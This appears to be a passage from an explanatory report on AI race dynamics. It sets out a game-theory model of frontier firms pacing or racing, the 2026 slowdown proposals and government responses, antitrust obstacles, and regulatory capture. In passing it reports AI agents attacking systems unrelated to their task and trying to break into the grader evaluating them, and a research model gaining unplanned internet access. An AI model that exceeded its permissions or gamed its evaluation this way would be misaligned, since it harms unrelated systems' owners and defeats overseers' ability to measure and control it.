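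This calculation compares only what the firms get if they both do the same thing. Predicting what they will do also requires checking whether either firm could gain by acting differently from the other, and the cutoffs in the table for that require separate values for α and β. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the lower cutoff is 0.02, where the joint outcomes are equal, and the upper cutoff is 0.05.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria |
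|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 | 50 | Racing only |
| 0.03 | 33 | 25 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 33 | 14 | Pacing only |

Both cutoffs come from the same trade-off. A firm at the threshold that paces for two years instead of racing gives up one unit of capability and avoids two years of hazard. If it paces alone, its profit falls by 10 per cent. If its rival paces too, the firm regains 6 of those 10 points, so its profit falls by only about 4 per cent. At a hazard of 0.03, two years of racing carry a risk of about 6 per cent, which is worth giving up 4 per cent of profit to avoid, but not 10 per cent.

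Both firms can therefore be stuck in a race that neither wants. If a firm is level with a racing rival, slowing down does not reduce the danger, because the rival will push the frontier past the threshold anyway. A leader can gain a short period of safety by slowing down, but it gives up its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that waits for its rival and then has to race anyway earns only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start, and that is enough to stop it from waiting.

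Firms in the same region can also avoid a race, because pacing is an equilibrium there too. Two firms that start level at the threshold can keep pacing if each would race forever once the other broke away. The leaders of two frontier developers have said they want something like this. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause that every competitor joined. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed.

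At a hazard of 0.01 the firms have no such way out, because they really are better off racing. Yet a hazard of 0.01 a year adds up to a 39 per cent chance of disaster within 50 years, and eventually to certainty. The firms accept this because they discount distant profits and expect to earn a great deal before a disaster happens. In this model, firms willingly accept moderate dangers and hold back only when a disaster is likely enough to threaten their own earnings.

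Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, joint pacing is worth 50 instead of 33, so firms facing a hazard of 0.01 no longer lose by pacing jointly. Alignment research therefore makes a given system safer and also reduces what firms give up by holding back. However, it may not end the race. Where the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

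An agreement that would have benefited both firms at the start can also be worth less to them than racing if they consider it later. Suppose the hazard is 0.03 and the firms are level with each other but already above the threshold. The agreement would require them to pause until safety catches up, while profits stay flat and the danger continues. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, they would rather keep racing if they have passed the threshold by more than about 3.2 years' worth of racing, which would mean a pause of more than six years.

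### What rivals can see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, developers have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn of the capability only on deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up can then race for the whole lag before its rival reacts. By then it has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which the rival cannot win back.

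If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing however long the lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. In the worked case, with a hazard of 0.03, the longest tolerable lag is about 12 years, so secrecy hardly matters. With a hazard of 0.021, just above the lower cutoff, the limit falls to about 13 months. Fiercer rivalry also shortens the tolerable lag. If α is 0.24 and β is 0.20, which leaves net growth at 0.04, the limit at a hazard of 0.03 falls from 12 years to 3. Nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real AI firms, so these figures illustrate how the limit changes but are not estimates of its actual value.

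The firms can relax the limit by letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased systems. The model probably understates the benefit, because it treats a capability as harmless until deployment. A dangerous system could escape from a laboratory or be stolen before release.

When a race continues over time, a firm that can see what its rivals do can match their restraint and respond to a breach with one of its own, which secrecy would prevent. This benefit of openness seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model act only once, so a team can use what it knows only to decide how much safety to give up.

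*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the effect of openness in a continuing race depends on how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. In its model, a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because the first to stop would fall behind for a long time before its rival followed.

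In the next case, each firm fears its rival may be of a kind that never stops. Both race until the disaster if they have very little trust, while two sensible firms almost always stop if they have a great deal. In between, better information can do harm. Two firms might agree to stop on the same day, but if each can quickly check whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to continue for a while and check first. In one example, each firm gives odds of only 0.09 to 1 that its rival is the kind that will stop. A simultaneous stop is possible if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, the firms race to disaster. Below about 0.56 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, although a large one would help.

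### Where the assumptions fail

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts about a handful of companies at the frontier. Economists disagree about whether more rivals would increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams usually do. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree for an industry with a fixed pool of money and talent, because dividing the pool among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at a wide range of mental tasks) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Askell and colleagues had noted that such a race makes sense for a firm only if it thinks a rival's victory would be worse still.

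One of the three, Polborn (2025), had reached the opposite conclusion with a different model. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk are possible, but adding more players reduces the recklessness. The safety case for merging AI firms therefore depends on which model is more accurate.

Assuming that firms care only about profit makes the outlook too bleak. Many people at these firms care whether their work hurts anyone, and Askell and colleagues call the assumption a worst case that they do not find plausible. They also warn that treating companies as profit-seekers can help make them so.

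Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of society's losses from a disaster. In the worked case, with a hazard of 0.01, joint racing is worth about 17 years of current profit more than joint pacing. At a discount rate of 0.05, the expected present value of a loss from the disaster is one-sixth of its size. A firm would therefore prefer joint pacing if it put the harm to others at more than 100 times its annual profit, or twice the firm's own value when racing. A disaster that ended the whole industry would probably do more harm than that, so a firm would prefer joint racing at this hazard only if it ignored the harm to the public.

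Competing firms do much of the safety research themselves, with staff and computing power that they could use to develop AI faster. The speed of that research, g, therefore depends partly on what they spend on it rather than being fixed from outside, and each firm can free ride on the other's research.

Making a technology safer can lead developers to take bigger risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either wait until they understand a technology or use it at once, in a safer or a more powerful version. Making the powerful version safer directly reduces risk, but it may also lead a state to use that version instead of the less powerful one. Some safety improvements therefore raise the total risk. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce it. That level is lower for bitter rivals, because they would have used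 the powerful version anyway.

The pacing arrangement can depend on the assumption that a disaster hurts both sides equally. Suppose the hazard is 0.03 but half of the possible disasters would leave one party unharmed. That party's hazard is then 0.015, so joint racing is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.015), or 40, to it, compared with 33 for pacing. The other party still gets only 25 from racing, but the arrangement breaks if even one party has a reason to race.

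Governments fit some of these assumptions better than firms do and others much worse. Assuming two players is reasonable for the contest between the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models that contest as a two-player game, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to it. But profit poorly describes what states want. A state may care less about its own gains than about whether its rival gains more. In the extreme case, which Armstrong and colleagues call an enmity of 1, it may regard the rival's victory as no better than a catastrophe.

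Safety progress is not fixed for states either, since they can pay for the research themselves and keep the results secret. They can hide their capabilities for longer than a company that needs to sell its product, so the lag that undermines pacing may also be longer. A state may also expect an accident in a rival's military system to do most of its damage on the rival's territory. Such an accident could also harm neutral countries, which have no part in the decision.

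Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a disaster would hurt all states equally, and that the state that loses the race can also affect the chance of one. The more the eventual loser's carelessness matters compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Caution is then a public good for the two states, and each supplies too little of it.

Hostility also changes which races are the most dangerous. Among firms, close races were usually the most dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find the same for moderately hostile states, because a state that has fallen behind tends to wait. A very hostile state that is behind, but not hopelessly so, will cut corners for a chance to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. They compare it to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by leaving the course. They expect that Russia might take such a gamble to catch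 up with an American weapon, but Britain would not.

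## The 2026 proposal to slow AI development and the governments that rejected it

In 2026 the leading AI firms and the governments of the United States and China had to respond to a proposal to slow down together. It began on 28 July, when 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later reached 1,171 signatories. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the means to slow them all at once.

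The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those means. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Endorsing it required little of them, since it left the next move to the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone sees the need, knows that the others see it, and knows that the others know this too. It could make each firm a little more confident that a rival would match its restraint.

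### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His proposal prompted Fudenberg and Koh to model pacing.

Amodei gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its own successors, and he feared that this could outpace attempts to control it. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the grader evaluating them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

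His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the other developers.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
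3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei did not propose to halt training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Current models show deception and other faults that researchers can study, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, waiting is worthwhile only if the safety threshold rises in the meantime, and Amodei claimed it would now rise faster than it would have in 2023. He accepted that delay has a downside; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

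Two rival chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, publicly backed him, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, counted leaders at Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. The racing models would predict this support from firms that see a serious danger but would lose too much by slowing down alone. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if the others agreed, because none of them had to give anything up to express support.

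Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this to reassure the firms and the US government. It was less attractive to China, which wants to close that lead, and to customers, who benefit when firms compete.

### Trump and the lead over China

President Trump responded the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted a need for some regulation but didn't say what it should be (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also dismissed the need for new rules, saying all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News,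 *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Within days, he had called the whole push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefited China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). Garekar found that Trump's allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

Trump claimed that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down, and that the predicted disasters would not happen. The first claim is about national interest, and an agreement that verifiably slowed China as well could answer it. The second is about the size of the danger. If it were true, neither country would have a safety reason to slow down, even if they trusted each other completely. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also race when the hazard is low.

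Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took a position between Trump's and Amodei's. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", but not if the country would lose its edge over China, which he considered a matter of national security. Someone with this view can accept a rule that doesn't slow development. Testing a model while engineers build the next one might qualify, but a limit on the rate of progress would not.

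European governments also reacted coolly. Hsiao reports that they said halting AI was not an option. Amodei had ruled out a halt himself, so this response leaves open whether those governments would accept a slower pace.

### Sacks and the antitrust waiver

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI "czar" until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and were free to slow down whenever they liked (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he opposed giving them anything in return. He wrote that they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. He thought that liability and market pressure already disciplined them. He also questioned the independence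 of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and that Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator.

Sacks was right that no law forces a company to build a more powerful model. But slowing down alone does little good if an equally advanced rival keeps racing. Askell and colleagues also noted that liability cannot make a developer pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns. The European Union will nonetheless strengthen liability from 9 December 2026 by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means that a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless.

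The charge that a slowdown would be a cartel has a serious legal basis. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute since 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including those that fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", by their actual effect on competition. A company that decides alone to delay a product has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply.

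An agreed slowdown can look a lot like a limit on output. If three developers each charge $20 a month and agree to hold back their better models for six months, their subscribers keep paying $20 for an older product, which hurts them much as a price rise would. The developers save some of the money they would have spent on outdoing one another. A cartel with no interest in safety could want the same agreement and would have every reason to call it a safety measure.

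A sincere motive might not protect the developers in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because, under the rule of reason, a court may consider whether an agreement harms competition but not whether competition itself is harmful. An industry that wants an exemption has to ask Congress for one.

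Safety is another reason to distrust agreements about the pace of research. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American car makers of conspiring to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. An agreement to slow AI research could do similar harm if it covered safety techniques as well as capabilities, which might happen if firms had trouble separating the two.

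Both the government and customers can sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Chatbot subscribers are natural plaintiffs because they buy directly from the developer. The Justice Department can tell companies beforehand that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits, so full protection would require legislation.

Antitrust law still lets the firms lobby together for a rule that binds them all, and courts usually examine common technical standards under the more lenient rule of reason. An agreement to run the same safety tests before release is therefore easier to defend than an agreement to limit how much models improve each year. The second step of Amodei's plan contained both, and the limit on progress most needs the waiver Sacks refused.

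### China and the chip controls

Amodei's essay also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in other countries. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". Stan observed that the ministry was treating an executive's personal essay as White House policy. The President had dismissed the essay the day before the ministry's remarks appeared.

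The state-run *Global Times* published more detailed versions of the objection from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation would eventually be needed but advocated restrictions meant to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

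From an American point of view, pacing and chip controls fit together, because a country with a longer lead can spend more time on safety before anyone overtakes it. China would see them as conflicting, since it would have to give up both speed and hardware. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, whereas chip controls are meant to keep the follower from catching up. The controls may also add to the danger if Stafford and colleagues are right that a very hostile state cuts the most corners when it is behind but still has some chance of winning.

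Trump thought the slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment. They could not both be right about which country would gain an advantage, but each side could reasonably fear that it would keep an agreement while the other secretly broke it. Amodei made his third step depend on verification for this reason, though he did not claim that the verification problem was solved.

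It is unclear from the commerce ministry's reply whether China would slow down if the United States dropped the chip controls, because China has reasons to oppose the controls whether or not anyone slows down. President Xi Jinping told Trump on 24 September that their countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Xi's message was friendlier than the ministry's, but he made no commitments.

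### Pauses, audits and an alert channel

Governments rejected the plan, but the parties still took some smaller steps, and OpenAI had already acted alone. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since begun training its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

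These pauses show that a firm will stop for a while when it finds a fault in its own systems, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay. In the worked example of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a year of racing adds about 10 per cent to a firm's profit, so a complete stop of 11 days would cost it only about 0.3 per cent. The kind of slowdown Amodei wanted, which might gain a year or two, would cost far more if rivals did not join in.

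On 29 September Trump and the leaders of the main American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised to have robust internal controls, let an independent external auditor check them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

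The accord covered audits and did not address the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord probably does little to build trust between competitors, because the auditors report to each company's own board. A moral obligation also does not change a firm's payoffs the way a fine would. However, the text left open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

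Meanwhile, on 20 September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. His proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Biden administration officials had held separate talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024.

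After the summit, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two outcomes from the Chinese side. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit but reported that some experts valued the new working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating. Trump seemed reluctant to do even this much, telling reporters on 29 September that he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading".

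On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down. A week later, just before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

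An alert channel is much easier to agree on than a slowdown because neither side has to give up its position, and a warning need not contain anything that would improve the other side's models. Bucknall and colleagues had judged, for similar reasons, that rivals could cooperate comparatively easily on written procedures. However, each government decides what to report, so the channel reveals little about whether the other side is secretly racing.

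### A dispute over how to measure the limit

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested a measure that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

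Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual word or fragment at position i. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words, its perplexity over them is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going below it.

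A limit based on a single number appeals to rivals who do not trust one another, because it leaves them less to argue about than a broad judgement of danger. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning. This stage of training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

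### Which disagreements an offer could settle

This episode involves all three kinds of opposition: over who pays for the public good, which version of it to have, and whether to have it at all.

| Dispute | Kind of opposition | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks and the developers, over an antitrust waiver | Who pays | A narrow waiver under public supervision |
| China's commerce ministry and Amodei, over chip controls | Which version | Pacing without tighter chip controls |
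| Altman, Brockman and Kaplan, over perplexity | Which version | A wider set of measures chosen jointly |
| Customers and the developers, over delayed products | Whether at all, for customers who would rather take the risk | A decision by Congress |
| Trump and the developers, over slowing down | Whether at all | Evidence of the danger, and proof that China would slow down too |

Sacks's objection belongs in the first row because he was willing to let the developers slow down at their own expense. He did not want customers to lose the protection of competition or victims to lose the right to sue. In practice, refusing the waiver also blocks a coordinated slowdown, the only kind most of the developers had supported. Someone who opposed any slowdown could take the same position.

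The commerce ministry's place in the table is also uncertain. It objected to a version of the plan that included chip controls, but no government has offered China a version without them. If the United States offered one and China still refused, its opposition would belong in the last row with Trump's.

Trump accepted audits and an alert channel but opposes safety measures that would slow the United States down. Sharing the burden differently or choosing a better measure of capability would not change his mind if he believes that the country will win the race and that the disasters are imaginary.

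## How safety arguments can protect established firms

When Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to form a cartel, he was adapting an old complaint about railways, airlines and oil refiners, that regulation often benefits the firms it restrains. An incumbent is a firm, profession or state whose position a new technology or competitor could weaken. Incumbents may favour safety rules that protect their position, whether or not the rules make anyone safer. What they call a public good could then be a private benefit to a few firms, at the expense of their customers and would-be rivals.

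### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic statement of this idea, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments can lawfully compel people in ways companies can't, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Subsidies, though apparently the simplest of these benefits, attract new firms that want a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his account, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new firm.

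The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, too little for most of them to fight about. The refiners had far more at stake and were few enough to organise, as Olson's logic requires.

Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were stricter where railway journeys were short and trucks were a greater threat to the railways.

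Scholars now call this regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators towards the private interests of those regulated. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the national pattern also has an innocent explanation, because thinly populated states have long railway journeys and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States deregulated its airlines and trucking, and it had begun to pass environmental laws that industry opposed. Carrigan and Coglianese's most important objection is that Stigler assumed the industry's interest conflicts with the public's, when a single rule can serve both.

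*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explained how such rules win public support. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly ones. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and gain customers when the law closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the same law on moral grounds, which makes it respectable, and the bootleggers profit without having to conspire with them.

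The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied this theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists, many of them "undoubtedly sincere", and the largest developers as the bootleggers. It thinks competition gives those developers a strong motive to support regulation. The lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023.

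### Rules that cost small developers more

Many costs of obeying a safety rule depend little on a firm's size. If testing, paperwork and lawyers cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies cope far better than small ones with the cost of proving that a medicine works, and many smaller American banks disappeared under the rules that followed the financial crisis.

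An incumbent may benefit even from a lenient rule. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy, including a former congressional staffer who thought that large companies might want the law to require only what they already do. They would then have no additional costs, while their competitors would have to catch up. Complying with such a rule could cost enough to keep a newcomer out, even if the rule were too weak to protect the public.

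Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, places its fuller duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Compliance is also a small part of the cost of competing at the frontier. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. A compliance cost of $5 million would be half of one per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar run.

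However, where safety follows the weakest-link rule, as containment does, the careless small developer may be the one that most needs regulating. Exempting it increases competition but gives up some safety. Peltzman's examples also don't show whether the rules were worth having, since a rule can drive out small firms and still do more good than harm.

### A slowdown and the price of AI

Four days after Amodei published his pacing plan, the writer Cory Doctorow gave a commercial explanation for it in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). He started from the fact that customers can switch chatbots very easily. At a trade show, he had asked makers of AI-powered gadgets what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, and all of them said they could switch with a click. He reasoned that a developer that spends billions on a model therefore has to start on the next one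 immediately or lose its customers to a competitor that does.

An agreement to stop competing would end this, but it would break antitrust law, and Chinese models, which are only about four months behind, would keep improving. Doctorow argued that alarm about superintelligence could remove both obstacles, because a government that believed in the danger would exempt the firms from antitrust law and ban the Chinese models. He added that big technology companies had colluded before, for example by secretly agreeing not to recruit one another's engineers.

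In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) rejects the philosophy behind the plan but believes that a concern for safety motivates it. He too argues that slower progress would, as a side effect, relieve several business problems that have built up because models improve so fast. One concerns the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Thompson had expected firms that build both a model and its harness to keep most of the profits. He became less sure after he built a harness himself and Microsoft told him that its own would accept models from many developers. If customers can swap the model without changing anything else, its developer has little power over prices. A slower race would give developers time to build products that are harder to leave.

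To estimate how much a slowdown could be worth, suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until something equally good is available for much less. The leading developers now replace their models every four months, and a slowdown would extend this to six.

| | Profitable months per model | Models per year | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone races** | 4 | 3 | $3 billion |
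| **Everyone slows down** | 6 | 2 | $6 billion |
| **Only the leading developers slow down** | 4 | 2 | $2 billion |

If everyone slows down, the developer doubles its profit and its customers wait longer for a better product. In the last row, the developers that are four months behind keep their speed, catch up after four months and bring the price down. A slowdown that leaves out cheap rivals therefore costs the leaders money, as the blogger thomaaaskirk argues in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*. Doctorow's explanation works only if the second half of the plot he describes, the ban on Chinese models, also happens. The chip controls that Amodei asked for would slow the makers of those models but leave their existing models on the market.

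Delay can also hurt a developer when its rivals are not delayed too. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, observed that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release. In the example, if a regulator delayed one firm's model by a month while its rivals carried on, the firm would lose its whole profit on that model. Ball's claim that government vetting is bad for business is therefore compatible with Doctorow's claim that a coordinated slowdown would be good for it.

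Whether a slowdown is profitable doesn't affect whether the danger is real. DuPont had commercial reasons when it backed limits on certain chemicals, but those chemicals were still destroying ozone. Doctorow dismisses the danger by calling the models word-guessing programs, but that claim needs its own evidence, and agents have already attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. His prediction about governments has also failed so far, because Washington refused the antitrust waiver. Even a government that accepted the danger would have alternatives to a waiver, such as supervising the slowdown itself and capping prices while it lasted.

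### Restrictions on open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Competition from these models limits what the leading firms can charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares the most used Chinese open-weight model, at $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. If a law banned the cheaper model, a customer for whom it was good enough would pay nearly 22 times as much per token for Opus. A ban on open weights would probably be worth more to an incumbent than any other measure proposed in the name of safety.

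There is also a good safety argument for some restriction on open-weight models. A developer can close the account of a customer who abuses its service, but it cannot recall parameters that people have already copied, and users can retrain an open model until it stops refusing harmful requests. This argument holds whether or not any firm profits from the restriction. The details of a restriction are better evidence of its purpose. A limit on releasing models that tests show to have dangerous biological skills would cover only the models that pose that danger. A ban on all open-weight models, or on all Chinese ones, would also remove harmless competitors.

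Thompson doubts that the leading firms need this protection. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (July 2026), he predicted that they would be fine, and he wanted the United States to encourage open models of its own. Industry lobbying can also favor open models. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that companies also tell policymakers not to regulate open-source models, on the ground that these models drive economic growth.

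### Who supplies the expertise

The firms that build frontier models know more about them than any regulator does, which lets them influence a law before anyone drafts it. Wei and colleagues' experts described several ways they do this. Companies publish their own safety policies, which officials then use as the starting point for regulation. They choose the measures of success, such as the diversity of the people in generated images, and draw attention away from effects on jobs or inequality. They also prefer to argue about engineering, which the former congressional staffer compared to debating military strategy with generals using the generals' own statistics, which the generals will always know better.

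Established firms also benefit from prestige. An expert at a research organisation said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside critics as out of date and present "the builders" as the only people who understand the technology. Academics could counter this influence, but many depend on the same companies for funding and the computing power needed for large experiments.

Established firms can exert this kind of influence through institutions that look neutral. Hassabis has proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that other AI leaders have endorsed the proposal. Such a body could make it harder for any one firm to skip testing. But if the firms supplied most of its staff and chose what it tested for, they could leave out tests whose results would embarrass them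 all.

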